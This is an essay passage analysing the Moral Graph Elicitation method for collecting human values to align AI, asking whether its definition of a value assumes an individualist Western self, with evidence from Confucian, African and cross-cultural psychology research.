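# Meaning-Based Definitions of Human Values Across Cultures

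## How interviews turn values into sources of meaning

Moral Graph Elicitation (MGE) is a method for finding out what people value, so that developers can train artificial intelligence (AI) systems to act on those values. A chatbot interviews people about choices that mattered to them and records what they paid attention to while choosing. The same people then judge which recorded values are wiser than others, and in what circumstances. Researchers at the Meaning Alignment Institute developed the method with a grant from OpenAI and tried it in 2023 on 500 Americans.

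The method defines a value as something a person attends to when choosing, provided the person considers attending to it part of living well. This definition sounds universal, but the interview may not suit everyone equally. Each person is interviewed alone about choices in their own life, and the aim is to find something they cherish behind every rule or cause. This may reflect how all human beings work, or only how people in Western, individualist societies have learned to describe themselves. In the second case, someone who thinks first of a duty to parents or of obedience to God would leave the interview with a record of something they did not quite mean. That would be a serious problem for MGE, which is meant to produce a single model that people all over the world can consider wise.

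### The trouble with preferences and slogans

Developers usually shape a language model's behaviour after it has learned from a very large body of text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, paid workers compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. In Constitutional AI, a model grades the answers against a short written list of principles. In a collective version, participants draft that list publicly on Pol.is, a website where they post short statements and vote on one another's.

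Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, object that none of these approaches defines what a value is before collecting values. The public drafting exercise produced statements such as "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should not give advice". Two people can vote for the same statement and mean quite different things by it. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman instead want an alignment target, a data structure that developers can turn into a training objective. They divide the work into eliciting values, reconciling them, and training a model on the result. Moral Graph Elicitation (MGE) covers the first two steps.

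*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025), a later paper by a larger group that includes all three inventors, argues more sharply against preferences. A ranking of options can't record the reasons behind it. If someone puts career before relationships, the ranking is the same whether they did so out of ambition or social pressure. Free text has the opposite weakness because it can contain anything, including political slogans that people repeat to show which side they are on.

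### What counts as a value

Klingefjord and colleagues define attentional policies as criteria that a person pays attention to when making a choice. For example, someone choosing a restaurant to catch up with a dear friend might check which places are open and look for one that allows an intimate conversation. Opening hours matter only as a means to having dinner, but intimacy is something the person wants to uphold, honour or cherish. Intimacy is therefore a constitutive attentional policy, which means that the person considers attending to it part of living well. In the method's strict sense, a value is a set of constitutive attentional policies that people often use together in the same kind of choice. The method's inventors also call such a value a source of meaning.

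The word "policy" comes from an earlier draft aimed at economists, *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice* (Edelman, 2021), which starts from a person who says something witty to colleagues. Economists would look at the person's choice of that remark over a weaker one. Edelman looks further back, to when the person began searching conversations for witty things to say, because that decision produced the options. Attention is scarce, so someone busy looking for the witty remark is not looking for the kind one. This is why Edelman trusts what people attend to more than what they say they value.

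How can an interviewer tell a constitutive policy from an instrumental one? Edelman's instrumental cases are a driver who watches the road so as not to crash and an employee who speaks carefully because the boss fires anyone who is imprecise. The constitutive case is a person who has become more honest with friends and now regards honesty as part of what a good friendship is. Edelman proposes several tests:

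- Ask why the policy is wise. A few reasons that all point to one outcome suggest an instrumental policy, while scattered reasons, with a sense of more to discover, suggest a constitutive one.
- Take the reasons away. If the person would gladly drop the policy and attend to something else, it was instrumental.
- Offer a clone to do the job. The driver would hand over the road at once. Few people would send a clone to be honest with their friends.
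- Ask where the attention goes. Someone following an instrumental policy keeps one eye on whether it is working.

In Edelman's experience, these tests almost always agree. This is an interviewer's impression, not a measurement, and the tests might not agree for people who act for other kinds of reasons.

A meaningful choice is one in which constitutive policies play a major role. The chooser sees the options as noble or base, profound or superficial, and not merely as more or less useful, a distinction that goes back to the philosopher Charles Taylor. Edelman gives the example of Janet, who believes in taking responsibility for her family and takes a soul-crushing job to feed her children. Her choice expresses a value if she was looking for ways to take responsibility, in which case she will have considered a wide variety of them. If she was looking for any job that paid, the choice expresses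 a tough situation instead. Whether her choice counts as expressing a value therefore depends largely on how many options she considered, and some people have fewer options to consider than others.

The definition excludes much of what people ordinarily call values. A preference is a ranking of options and a goal is a state of affairs to bring about, and neither has to involve anything the person cherishes. A norm is a shared rule. A slogan, which Klingefjord and colleagues call an ideological statement, is meant to justify one social order over another. Their example is a Christian girl who asks ChatGPT what to do about a pregnancy. "Pro-choice" is a slogan and "freedom" is too vague to judge an answer by, but "Can I help find actions the person can take that affirm their autonomy?" is a usable criterion, supplied by a real participant. On the other side, "follow the word of the religious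 leader" is a rule, and the corresponding criterion, also from a real participant, is whether the answer helps her find people in her life with more wisdom and experience.

Edelman is more explicit about the exclusions: visions of what is right for everyone or for a group, such as what a family should be like or how a father should behave; political causes; and standards that people conform to or push others to conform to. Edelman grants that people commonly call these things "values" but excludes them anyway. This is the most important exclusion for a cross-cultural test, because a shared understanding of how a father should behave is an obvious candidate for something that people live by and did not choose.

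### The interview

In the American trial, each participant first chose one of three scenarios, each a message that ChatGPT might receive. One came from the Christian girl considering an abortion. In another, a parent asked how to make a 10-year-old son behave when he spent all his time at the computer and refused to do his homework. The third asked ChatGPT to describe the weapons that rioters used in the storming of the United States Capitol on 6 January 2021. The participant said what ChatGPT should consider in its reply, and a chatbot running on GPT-4, an OpenAI model, continued the interview.

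Most people describe their values as goals, rules or slogans rather than as things they attend to. The chatbot's instructions give it four ways to draw out what a participant attends to. It usually begins by asking what the participant pays attention to when making similar choices by the value in question. If the answer is a rule, the chatbot asks what good thing the rule is meant to make possible. It can also ask about a time when the participant lived by the value and what they attended to then. If no story comes to mind, it asks about a role model who embodies the value and what that person would notice.

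Once the chatbot has a list of criteria, it checks that they are constitutive for the participant and not just useful. A separate prompt then turns them into a values card with a title, a one-line summary and the list of policies. The participant can keep editing the card until satisfied.

The cards are much more specific than the words people use in surveys. Klingefjord and colleagues show three that could all be called honesty. A person guided by "Epistemic Humility" attends to doubts about a claim that come from the limits of their methods. Someone guided by "Honest Exchange" looks for precise phrasings and for openings in which the other person can share what they know. Someone guided by "Embodied Authenticity" attends to bodily sensations of openness or constriction that show whether they fully endorse their own words. The cards are a real advance on one-word values because they distinguish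 between people who would tick the same box on a questionnaire. They should also be useful across cultures, where one translated word can cover even larger differences.

The interview's inventors also designed it as a filter. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, a design document from August 2023, gives "white supremacy" as an example of something that does not qualify as a value. The chatbot would keep asking questions until it reached a motive that others could relate to, such as "protecting my community", and that the participant would accept as the real one. The same document describes the interview as filtering out collective goals. Because the filter works on the form of an answer, it could also exclude a harmless answer framed in terms of what a group is owed.

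The next step is deduplication, because building a graph of shared values requires recognising when two people hold the same one. Before the participant sees a new card, the software compares it with a pool of existing cards. It represents the cards' attentional policies as points in a mathematical space where similar meanings lie close together, finds the new card's neighbours, and uses a language model to judge whether any of them expresses the same value. The written standard is strict. People following either card would have to pay attention to exactly the same things, each card's author would have to feel that the other card fully captured their concern, and the cards would need about the same level of detail. Both authors would have to regard any remaining difference as an oversight. If the software finds a match, the participant sees the older card and says how well it represents them.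 Otherwise, the new card joins the pool.

When Klingefjord and colleagues asked participants afterwards, 95% felt that the deduplicated card represented them well. Still, the wording a person receives depends on who was interviewed earlier. In a graph that covered several countries, a participant in Lagos could receive a card worded for someone in Ohio because a language model classified them as attending to the same things.

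### From cards to a graph

A model cannot determine from the cards alone which value to follow when two conflict. Klingefjord and colleagues reject voting and averaging as ways to resolve these conflicts because values depend on circumstances and people learn. They write that averaging would yield "the fat middle of wisdom".

Participants judge which values are wiser, in a technical sense of the word. A person considers value $v_a$ wiser than value $v_b$ in context $c$ if, once they have learned to choose by $v_a$, they no longer need $v_b$ in $c$. This can happen because $v_a$ clarifies what was really important about $v_b$, or because it balances $v_b$ with other important values. Such a change is a wisdom upgrade, but deciding that something entirely different matters more is only a shift in focus and does not count. The context $c$, called a moral context, is a short text such as "When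 advising someone in distress" that a language model extracts from the scenario.

Few people could apply that definition without help, so GPT-4 writes stories to illustrate it. It first groups cards that might be more and less wise versions of each other. For each pair, it writes down what both values are really about, what the move from one to the other clarified, and how each attentional policy changed. It then turns this into a short first-person story by someone who made the move, such as from discipline to curiosity in raising a child. Each participant reads three stories that the software picks because they are close to the participant's own concerns, and answers yes, no or not sure when asked whether the person became wiser. If a majority agrees, an arrow between the two values is added to the graph.

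The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, the first report on the trial from October 2023, gives a stricter rule than the 2024 paper. The team threw out an arrow if a substantial minority thought it should point the other way, or if the answers were too scattered among "wiser", "less wise", "unrelated" and "unsure". Disagreement about direction eliminated only 2 of the 71 possible arrows with enough votes to consider. This is remarkably little dissent for topics like abortion, though GPT-4 had written every story to make the move look like a gain.

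The finished moral graph is a collection of five things, which the 2024 paper writes as $G_m = (S, C, U, V, E)$:

- $S$, the scenarios, situations in which it is unclear how a language model should behave;
- $C$, the moral contexts;
- $U$, the users, meaning the participants;
- $V$, the values, as deduplicated cards;
- $E$, the edges or arrows, each recording that a user thinks one value wiser than another in a particular context.

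The whole procedure is then a function, $MGE: (S, U) \to (C, V, E)$, that takes scenarios and people and returns contexts, values and arrows. Nothing in the notation is specific to American culture, so a society's way of life can affect the output only through the choice of scenarios and participants, or through the definitions, prompts and language model inside the function.

To find the winning values in each context, the team uses PageRank, the algorithm that Google's founders devised for ranking web pages. A page ranks high if pages that themselves rank high link to it. For values, an arrow from $u$ to $v$ means that $v$ is wiser, and in its standard form the score of $v$ is

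$$PR(v) = \frac{1-d}{N} + d \sum_{u \to v} \frac{PR(u)}{L(u)}$$

where $N$ is the number of values, $L(u)$ is the number of arrows leaving $u$, and $d$ is a constant, usually 0.85. Suppose one participant judges A wiser than B, and another judges D wiser than A. On a simple count A and D tie with one vote each. Under PageRank the scores of B, A and D stand in the proportion 1 : 1.85 : 2.57, because D inherits part of what A received.

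The Meaning Alignment Institute argued in its design document that if Alice thinks Betty's value wiser than her own, and Betty thinks the same of Carla's, then Alice has in effect endorsed Betty's judgement and can be counted as supporting Carla's value. This assumes that Alice's trust in Betty extends to Betty's choice of whom to trust. A person can think a neighbour wiser about children without accepting her choice of guru. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they assume transitivity, and they have evidence for about one step in such a chain.

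### The American trial

The team recruited its 500 participants through Prolific, an online platform for research studies, to match the United States population by age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with one small cycle, where the judgements of wisdom form a loop.

About 97% of participants reached a values card, including people who opened with "Abortion is murder". The chatbot can therefore lead almost any American to a card. But since a card is the conversation's only successful outcome, this result does not show that participants already held the values on their cards before the interview.

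Participants' endorsement of their values is better evidence. In the survey afterwards, 89.1% felt well represented, and those whose first messages were more ideological were as satisfied as the others that their values expressed what they cared about. About 70% said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75% had gained respect for the other participants. The Meaning Alignment Institute also reports that Republicans endorsed their own values even more strongly than Democrats did. This suggests that the process does not turn conservatives into liberals, or that if it does, they still endorse the result. But most of the Republicans and Democrats grew up in the same country. If the definition of value contains an American idea of the self, both groups would find it natural, so their agreement would not reveal this assumption.

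The most quoted figure is another 89%, which has been reported in four different ways. In the body of the 2024 paper, Klingefjord and colleagues describe showing each participant their own value with two neighbours in the graph, one that others had judged wiser and one less wise. They asked whether the participant's value had ended up in a fair position, and 89% said yes. The appendix gives 89% as the share of people with a "less wise" value who endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. The abstract gives it as the share who thought the final graph fair, and Edelman and colleagues later report it as the share who found both the process and the output fair. The question supports only the first and narrowest of these readings, because participants were judging three cards rather than the whole graph of 85.

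For comparison, the team ran two exercises on Pol.is, each with 300 Americans from equivalent samples. One repeated an earlier public drafting of rules for a chatbot. The other covered the abortion scenario and used the first 25 replies from the MGE interviews as its opening statements. MGE scored higher on every relevant question, but I doubt this tells us much about the definition of value. A chatbot patiently interviewed the MGE group for a quarter of an hour, while the Pol.is participants voted on a list of statements, so it is no surprise that the interviewed group felt better understood. A fair test of the definition would compare MGE with an equally patient interview built on a different idea of what values are.

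Participants were about as willing to apply cards from other scenarios (38.3% of the times they saw one) as cards from the scenario they had picked (38.2%). The researchers interpret this as a sign that the values generalise, but it might equally mean that the cards are broad enough to suit most occasions.

The other result is about expertise. In 60 conversations, the participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The value that came up most often in these conversations, in 22% of them, was "Informed Autonomy". As more judgements came in, its PageRank position rose to the top while its position by direct votes slipped slightly. The paper interprets this as relevant experience gaining influence without anyone having appointed the experts. That may be right, though this is one value in one scenario. Because the participants were Americans and the value centers on autonomy, we would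 expect the same result whether the graph finds wisdom or what Americans already admire.

These are all opinions about the process. Nobody in the trial had used a model trained on the graph, and the Meaning Alignment Institute itself expected satisfaction to fall once moral graphs had consequences that some people disliked. The participants may also have been well disposed toward AI. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), a review of the ten projects the company funded, reports that some teams found people recruited online to be more optimistic about AI and more supportive of how AI models behave.

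### Beyond the United States

The Meaning Alignment Institute raised the problem of culture before it had interviewed anyone for the trial. In its design document, it imagined a system that worked better for Europeans and Americans than for Nigerians, because of differences in English or schooling, or because other groups became frustrated and gave up. It also worried that the method favours introspective people, and that the chatbot might steer people's answers and give them cards that do not represent their true position. Better translation or more patience could fix the problems with English and frustration. Steering is harder to fix if it comes from the definition of values, because then even a well-conducted interview in fluent Yoruba would steer people's answers.

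Evidence on any of this has been slow to come. In October 2023 the Meaning Alignment Institute planned a global run with 100 scenarios and estimated that participants and computing would cost 50,000 dollars. The next step to get funding was instead a project, described by Klingefjord in *Wise AI*, to generate synthetic data according to the same theories of moral learning and train an open model on it. The institute also listed a "large-scale synthetic moral graph" among its active projects. A language model can produce many cards and arrows, but this output can't show whether people in Kano, for example, recognise themselves in them.

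Klingefjord and colleagues used an American sample because of cost, and they write that "it remains to be seen" how well the process works in countries with very different cultures, such as Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates. In December 2025, Edelman and colleagues still listed as an open question whether approaches like MGE can capture collective values across "larger, more diverse populations".

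## Does the definition assume an individualist self?

The suspicion that MGE builds in a Western picture of the person comes down to a short argument:

1. The definition counts a criterion as a value only if the person finds attending to it part of living well. It sets aside norms, rules and other people's expectations.
2. In many traditions, living well consists of fulfilling roles and obligations.
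3. So the method discards or rewrites the values of people in those traditions.

This argument has a gap. Suppose a woman in Seoul regards caring for her father as part of living well. Attending to his needs then passes the test in the first sentence of premise 1, so MGE ought to record it as one of her values. Premise 2, taken at full strength, seems to support the method. The conclusion that MGE discards her value follows only if the method also excludes obligations that people find constitutive, just because they are obligations. The inventors' texts are inconsistent about whether it does.

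### Obligations in and out of the definition

The strictest text is an early checklist of Edelman's for people drafting values cards. They should check that they live by the value because it is directly part of the good life for them, and not because of a goal or a fear, such as the wish to be accepted. They should also check that it is neither an internalised norm, meaning a social rule that a person has taken over and follows without outside pressure, nor a way to meet other people's expectations. Since fear and expectations have their own entries, the entry on internalised norms must cover rules that a person follows willingly. Taken literally, this would exclude most of what people learn at home, including honesty, which hardly anyone works out alone.

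The 2021 draft is milder. In a footnote, Edelman grants that people often try to be inclusive or feminine because of a vision of how society should be, and calls this instrumental if they do it "merely" to spread the vision or conform to it. Femininity would still count as a value for a woman who conforms but also finds it part of living well. The draft allows for values that belong to institutions. Intellectual humility is meaningful to scientists and also keeps science working, whereas the things a scientist does merely to get tenure are not values. The same reasoning applies to families, which are institutions too. Patience with an ageing parent could be constitutive of being a good son, while keeping up appearances for the neighbours would not be.

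The 2024 paper is closer to the draft than to the checklist. Klingefjord and colleagues write that people who become parents or doctors develop values specific to those roles, such as a good bedside manner. Their chatbot checks that a policy isn't merely instrumental, but they don't mention a check for internalised norms. A strict reader of the checklist would have rejected one card from the American trial, "Religious Adherence", which lists feelings of loyalty when keeping to religious principles.

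So premise 1 is true of the checklist but not of the published definition, which admits any obligation that the person considers part of living well. MGE therefore doesn't have to discard such obligations, but the objection that it rewrites them is harder to answer.

In a table comparing kinds of guiding principle, Klingefjord and colleagues list "Authority" and "Tradition" as values in the vague, everyday sense, alongside more precise criteria that participants supplied. One of these criteria is whether ChatGPT can help the pregnant girl see her life "from the eyes of someone older", which treats the elder as a source of perspective. In a tradition of deference, an elder may also be someone whose judgement settles the matter, or to whom the girl owes an explanation. The participant may not have meant either of these, but someone who did would need a different criterion from the one the table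 offers as the usable form of authority and tradition.

The theory behind the rewriting, as Edelman describes it in Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *Aligning society with our deepest values and sources of meaning* (2024), is that the things people personally find meaningful are the underlying reason for their slogans and norms. A word like "responsibility" mixes a norm with a way of living that someone finds meaningful. The chatbot interview is meant to extract the way of living, which is why it includes a question about what good thing a rule is there to make possible.

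For some obligations this gets the order wrong. A daughter may find it meaningful to sit with her sick father because she owes it to him. If the chatbot asks what good thing the duty makes possible, she can honestly answer, for example, closeness or a chance to show gratitude. But these are results of the duty, and she was sitting there because of the duty itself.

### Strong evaluation and authenticity

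The definition's central philosophical idea is strong evaluation, which Charles Taylor introduced in the 1970s, most fully in "What Is Human Agency?" (1977). Taylor starts from Harry Frankfurt's observation that people have desires about their own desires, then distinguishes weak from strong evaluation. Meijer (2018), in *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*, illustrates the distinction with someone eating ice cream on a beach. Choosing vanilla over strawberry is weak evaluation, because neither flavour is worthier. If a child is drowning, the person drops the ice cream and thinks worse of anyone who would rather finish it. This is strong evaluation, because it judges desires, motives or whole ways of life as higher or lower. Klingefjord and colleagues take their description of a meaningful choice from Taylor almost word for word.

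Taylor says that strong evaluation isn't a Western idea and that no one could be a full human agent without it. One argument is that people who deny strong evaluation still do it. Utilitarians officially recognise only pleasure and pain, yet they treat sympathy as something people ought to feel rather than a taste some happen to have. Another argument is that nobody could stop caring about drowning children and think this mattered no more than a change in their favourite flavour.

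Owen Flanagan objected in 1990 that Taylor asks for too much reflection, since many people have a good sense of who they are without ranking their motives in words. The objection matters for MGE because, as Edelman concedes, finding people's constitutive policies takes more introspection and articulacy than finding their preferences. But being articulate is different from being an individualist. For example, a farmer can find it shameful to abandon one's parents without being able to explain why.

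Authenticity is a different idea with a much shorter history. Taylor tells that history in *Sources of the Self* (1989), a book about how people in the modern West came to think of themselves as selves, and summarises it in *Précis of Sources of the Self* (1994) as the rise of an inwardness "peculiar to the modern West". Augustine turned inward to look for God. In the late Renaissance this inward turn changed and developed in two directions, one towards self-control, with Descartes as its spokesman, and one towards self-exploration, which Montaigne began. The Reformation meanwhile moved the centre of the good life from the monastery and the battlefield to work and family. The Romantics drew on all this and on Herder's ideal of authenticity, the idea that every individual, and every people, has an original way of being human and must be true to it.

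Taylor's own history shows that people can evaluate strongly without holding an ideal of authenticity. Medieval Europeans who ranked contemplation above trade, or courage above comfort, were making strong evaluations, but they did not think a knight had to discover his own way of being brave. Taylor also writes that strong evaluations are "not rendered valid by our own desires, inclinations, or choices", which makes them sound more like obligations than self-discovery. Authenticity is one of the things a person can value strongly, and it became an ideal late in the history Taylor describes.

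MGE requires only strong evaluation, but authenticity also recurs in its texts. Klingefjord and colleagues describe a meaningful choice as one that people understand as bound up with their "character or identity". Edelman writes that honesty is constitutive of good relationships, then adds in a footnote that this means good relationships for this agent, at least. Edelman and colleagues want AI assistants to help users pursue their "authentic values" and worry that bad assistants would erode a "self-authored life". None of this follows from the idea that some desires are nobler than others.

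The parts of strong evaluation that the method leaves out are just as important. The definition requires only that a person consider a criterion part of living well. This is not a fault of the interview itself, since an interviewer can hardly record more than what people consider. But someone who strongly values loyalty to parents usually thinks that the standard would still hold if they stopped feeling it and that it holds for their brothers too, and the card has no place to record either belief.

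The slant shows most clearly in an example from the Clearer Thinking interview. Edelman takes the slogan "My Body, My Choice" and looks for the value behind it: people have information about their own lives that others lack, and they grow by wrestling with their own decisions. Put that way, Edelman says, the idea isn't politically divisive at all. Among Americans that may well be true. But the new version still assumes that the decision is one person's to wrestle with, and a family that settles marriages and careers together would not call it neutral. (Experiments on whether people in such families want to choose for themselves come in the next section.)

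### Persons made of relationships

Roger Ames and Henry Rosemont, two American scholars of Chinese philosophy, are the boldest defenders of Premise 2. In *The Chinese Classic of Family Reverence* (2009), and in Ames's *Confucian Role Ethics* (2011), they deny that the early Confucians believed in a self that exists first and takes on roles afterwards. On their reading, a person is the daughter of these parents, the teacher of those students and the neighbour of that family. She lives these roles rather than merely playing them, and without them there would be nobody to have values. Being good means being good as a daughter or as a teacher, and people learn how to do this in the family.

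If Ames and Rosemont are right, then asking what someone cherishes behind the role is a mistake, because there is no one behind it. Other specialists disagree. Bryan Van Norden, in *Virtue Ethics and Consequentialism in Early Chinese Philosophy* (2007), reads the Confucians as concerned above all with character, which people train and exercise in their roles. The *Classic of Family Reverence* itself gives sons some independence. When a student asks whether a son who obeys his father's every command counts as filial, Confucius is appalled and replies that a son has to protest when his father is about to do wrong. Filial duty therefore also requires a son to pay attention to whether his father is acting rightly, which would fit easily on a values card.

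African philosophers have had a similar dispute. Ifeanyi Menkiti, a Nigerian philosopher, argues in "Person and Community in African Traditional Thought" (1984) that Western thinkers define a person by some feature that an individual could have alone, such as reason or memory. In the tradition he describes, people become persons gradually, as they grow into a community and meet its obligations, and some fail. Kwame Gyekye, a Ghanaian philosopher, replied that Menkiti overstates the community's role. He drew on Akan thought to argue that people are born into relationships but also have a capacity for moral judgement, which allows them to question and even reject what their community does.

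Thaddeus Metz, who works in South Africa, tried to turn this family of ideas into a principle in "Toward an African Moral Theory" (2007). In the version Metz prefers, an act is right just insofar as it produces harmony and reduces discord. Harmony combines sharing a way of life with goodwill towards the people who share it. The principle doesn't require people to do what their community expects. They could follow it by looking for ways to join in others' projects and improve others' lives, and both of these are attentional policies.

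Metz's and Gyekye's theories therefore fit into MGE fairly easily, but Menkiti's doesn't. If becoming a person depends on what one has done for a community, then people can't judge alone whether they are living well, and a private chat with a language model leaves out others whose judgment is needed.

Some Western philosophers also doubt that individuals are self-sufficient. The essays that Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar collected in *Relational Autonomy* (2000) start from the fact that people learn to judge for themselves from those who raise them, argue with them and take them seriously. On this view, autonomy depends on relationships rather than competing with them. This rules out an oversimplified version of premise 2, in which only Westerners have individual selves and everyone else is defined by social roles.

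Relational theorists disagree, however, about the issue behind Edelman's check for internalised norms. Marilyn Friedman holds that a woman who reflects on a traditional role and endorses it can be autonomous, whatever the role demands. Stoljar thinks that endorsement is not enough when the norm is oppressive. A woman who has absorbed a demeaning idea of what women are for may endorse it on reflection because the idea has shaped how she reflects. The check is a mistake if Friedman is right, but if Stoljar is right, removing it in the name of cultural respect would mean recording some people's subordination as their values. Using the check, however, requires first deciding which norms are oppressive, and that requires a view about which ways of life are good.

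Premise 2 still holds in a modest form. In several large traditions, roles and obligations make up much of living well. Most of these philosophers still think people have some judgement of their own, which an interview can draw on. Only the strongest views, those of Menkiti and of Ames and Rosemont, rule out the kind of person the interview assumes.

### A grammar for values

Edelman and colleagues give the best reply to the objection. They place MGE in a wider family of methods that they call thick models of value. The word "thick" comes partly from philosophers, who use it for concepts such as courage and cruelty that both describe and evaluate, and partly from anthropologists, for whom a thick description of a gesture includes what it means to the people who make it. A thick model specifies the form of a value or norm and leaves open which values and norms people have. Edelman and colleagues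 compare it to a grammar, which determines what counts as a sentence but not what anyone says. They also compare it to a type system, the part of a programming language that rejects nonsense such as adding a number to a name.

This scheme represents norms separately from values. Edelman and colleagues criticize preferences partly because preferences cannot represent what it means to bow in greeting, or how people decide by asking what is appropriate for someone in their role. They want models that cover shared norms, social roles and commitments to others. A second model would therefore represent a filial duty as a norm if it did not qualify as a value.

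This plan largely answers the objection that the definition discards norms. MGE does not currently carry it out, because a moral graph contains values, contexts and arrows but no norms. A developer who trained a model on the graph alone would leave out everything that belongs in the second model.

The division between norms and values is also a problem, because something can be both. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 325*, a conversation about the paper, Edelman's rule of thumb is that people feel everyone has to go along with a norm, while with a value they would be glad to learn from someone wiser. Respect for parents fits both descriptions, since people expect it of others and also admire and imitate those who are especially good at it. The scheme would have to list it twice, as a rule about parents and as something a person attends to, and neither entry would record that the person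 attends to it because of the rule.

Edelman especially likes a model of norms by Tan Zhi-Xuan, one of the paper's lead authors. The model estimates what people want and infers norms from patterns of behaviour that their wants do not explain, such as stopping to hold a door. This should work well when people follow a norm against their own desires. But in the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius, he says that at seventy he could follow his heart's desires without overstepping the mark. Confucians would see this as having fully learned the norms, yet the model would detect none, because his desires would explain his behaviour.

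The podcast host asked Edelman how to keep a grammar of values from building in its designers' own values. Edelman treated this as a question about what the grammar can express and proposed testing whether it can express already known norms and values but can't express things that are neither. The test is sensible, but its result depends on who chooses the examples for each group. Edelman's examples on the show were styles of honesty, such as epistemic humility and owning up to things.

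Sayings from the *Analects* are a harder test, with mixed results. Confucius complains that people now call a son filial if he feeds his parents, though people feed their dogs and horses too. For him, being filial requires reverence, and the difficult part is the look on one's face. This is already nearly a values card. The son attends to whether his manner makes his mother feel like a burden, and sending a clone in his place would miss the point.

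A second saying forbids a student to look at, listen to, say or do anything contrary to ritual. This is more literally a policy about attention than most cards are. But Edelman's checklist requires every line on a card to name something the person wants to attend to, with no negative wording, so the student would have to restate the teaching in positive terms before it could be accepted.

The definition fails in the third case. Zai Wo, another student, wants to shorten the mourning for a parent from three years to one. Confucius asks whether he would feel at ease eating good rice and wearing fine clothes so soon. Zai Wo says he would. Confucius tells him to go ahead, but calls him inhumane once he has left the room. Under MGE's definition, the long mourning is not among Zai Wo's values, because his answer shows that he doesn't consider it part of living well. Confucius takes the same answer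 as a sign that something is wrong with Zai Wo. The method can partly remedy this, since Confucius could submit a card too and other participants could judge it wiser. But that would record only what they think of the two cards, not the claim that Zai Wo owes his parents the mourning whether he feels it or not. Commands from God are also held to bind people regardless of what they feel, which is why religious commitment needs a section of its own.

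Edelman and colleagues nearly concede the general point. In a footnote about preferences, they argue that nobody can choose which questions to ask without some theory of what values are, so every elicitation method embeds "assumptions about what is worth caring about". They conclude that researchers should admit this openly, and their argument applies equally to their own grammar.

The comparison with language is a good one, but it works against those who make it. The linguist Roman Jakobson observed in 1959 that languages differ less in what they can convey than in what they must convey. English speakers can choose whether to show deference, while Korean speakers have to pick a verb ending that suits their relationship to the listener, even to remark on the weather. A values card requires its author to state what they attend to, but not to whom they owe that attention, who taught them to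 give it, or who could release them from it. They may volunteer these things, but none of the chatbot's four ways of asking is designed to bring them out. The software also compares only the attentional policies when it searches for duplicates, so a woman who watches over her father out of affection and one who does so because she owes it to him could easily end up with the same card.

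## Choice and autonomy across cultures

MGE learns what people value from choices they remember. This works only if people can find choices in their past and think those choices reveal something about them. Psychologists have tested both assumptions, and their results depend heavily on what they mean by choice.

Three notions are often confused. Having options means that more than one course of action is open. Independence means acting without relying on other people or deferring to them. Endorsement means acting for reasons one stands behind, and many psychologists reserve the word "autonomy" for it. Suppose a woman marries the man her parents picked, having met no other candidate and taken their word for him. She had few options and little independence, yet she may stand behind the marriage completely. Conversely, a smoker alone at home with a full packet can choose whether to smoke, and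 nobody is telling him what to do, but he may smoke while wishing he didn't want to.

MGE's definition of a value requires something close to endorsement, which a person can give without having had alternatives or having decided alone. But the interview identifies values by asking about choices, so it would work poorly in a society where people rarely see their conduct as chosen, even if the definition suited that society well.

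### Children whose mothers chose for them

The best-known experiment is in *Rethinking the Value of Choice* (1999) by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper. They gave anagrams to about a hundred Anglo-American and Asian-American children, aged seven to nine, in San Francisco. Some children picked which anagrams to solve and which marker to write with. An experimenter picked for a second group, and a third group heard that their mothers had picked. The second and third groups actually received whatever the first group had chosen, so the groups differed only in who they thought had made the choice.

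The blogger Ethan Zuckerman, reporting on a talk by Iyengar, writes that the Anglo-American children did best when they chose for themselves. By Iyengar's account, they solved about two and a half times as many anagrams as when someone else chose, with little difference between the experimenter and their mother. The Asian-American children did best when they believed their mothers had chosen, second best when they chose for themselves, and worst when the experimenter chose. In a second study, which used a computer game for practising maths, classmates or children from another school made the choices. Asian-American children were again most motivated when people they trusted had chosen for them.

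These children didn't need to choose in order to care about a task, but it mattered who chose, since a stranger's choice motivated them least. Hernandez and Iyengar, in *What Drives Whom?*, explain such results by saying that people from cultures that stress interdependence are more "collectively agentic", meaning they see the group as the one that acts. A simpler explanation is that the children willingly adopted their mothers' choice as their own. Iyengar and Lepper varied who chose but did not measure whether the children endorsed the choice, so their results fit both explanations.

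In *Who Makes the Choice?* (2008), a set of studies with schoolchildren in Hong Kong, Xue-hua Bao and Shui-fong Lam distinguished choosing an activity from endorsing it. Making their own choice mattered less to children who felt close to the mother or teacher who chose for them. But children who endorsed what they were doing tended to be more motivated, even if they felt close to that adult.

That fits MGE's definition fairly well. A girl who solves anagrams because her mother picked them is attending to something, perhaps to doing them the way her mother wanted, and she might consider this part of being a good daughter. But an interview question about a choice she had made would not fit her case, because her mother made the choice.

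### Pens, shirts and preferences

Choosing could still mean different things to adults who do it every day. *Let Your Preference Be Your Guide?* (Savani, Markus and Conner, 2008) compared students in northern California with students at prestigious colleges in Mumbai. The Mumbai students came from middle- and upper-class families, watched MTV and had plenty of money to spend, so both groups had many options.

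The Indian students had preferences as clear as the Americans'. They rated how much they liked 72 items, such as shirts, cups and umbrellas, about as fast as the Americans did, and their ratings varied slightly more from item to item. The groups differed in how often they chose what they liked best. When 30 students in each country picked one item from each of 16 sets of four, the Americans took the item they had rated highest 73% of the time and the Indians 63%. When students chose a real pen to keep, 84% of 49 Americans and 62% of 60 Indians took their favourite. Savani and colleagues wondered whether the Indians were avoiding the pen they thought most expensive out of modesty, but they found no sign of this in a follow-up with 102 more students.

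Two further experiments took the choice away from some students. In one, with 68 Americans and 97 Indians, the experimenter let some students choose a pen, then apologised that it was the last of its kind and gave them a different one. In the other, with 59 Americans and 47 Indians, the experimenter chose the pen for some of them. In both experiments, the Americans liked a pen less if they hadn't chosen it, while the Indians liked it just as much.

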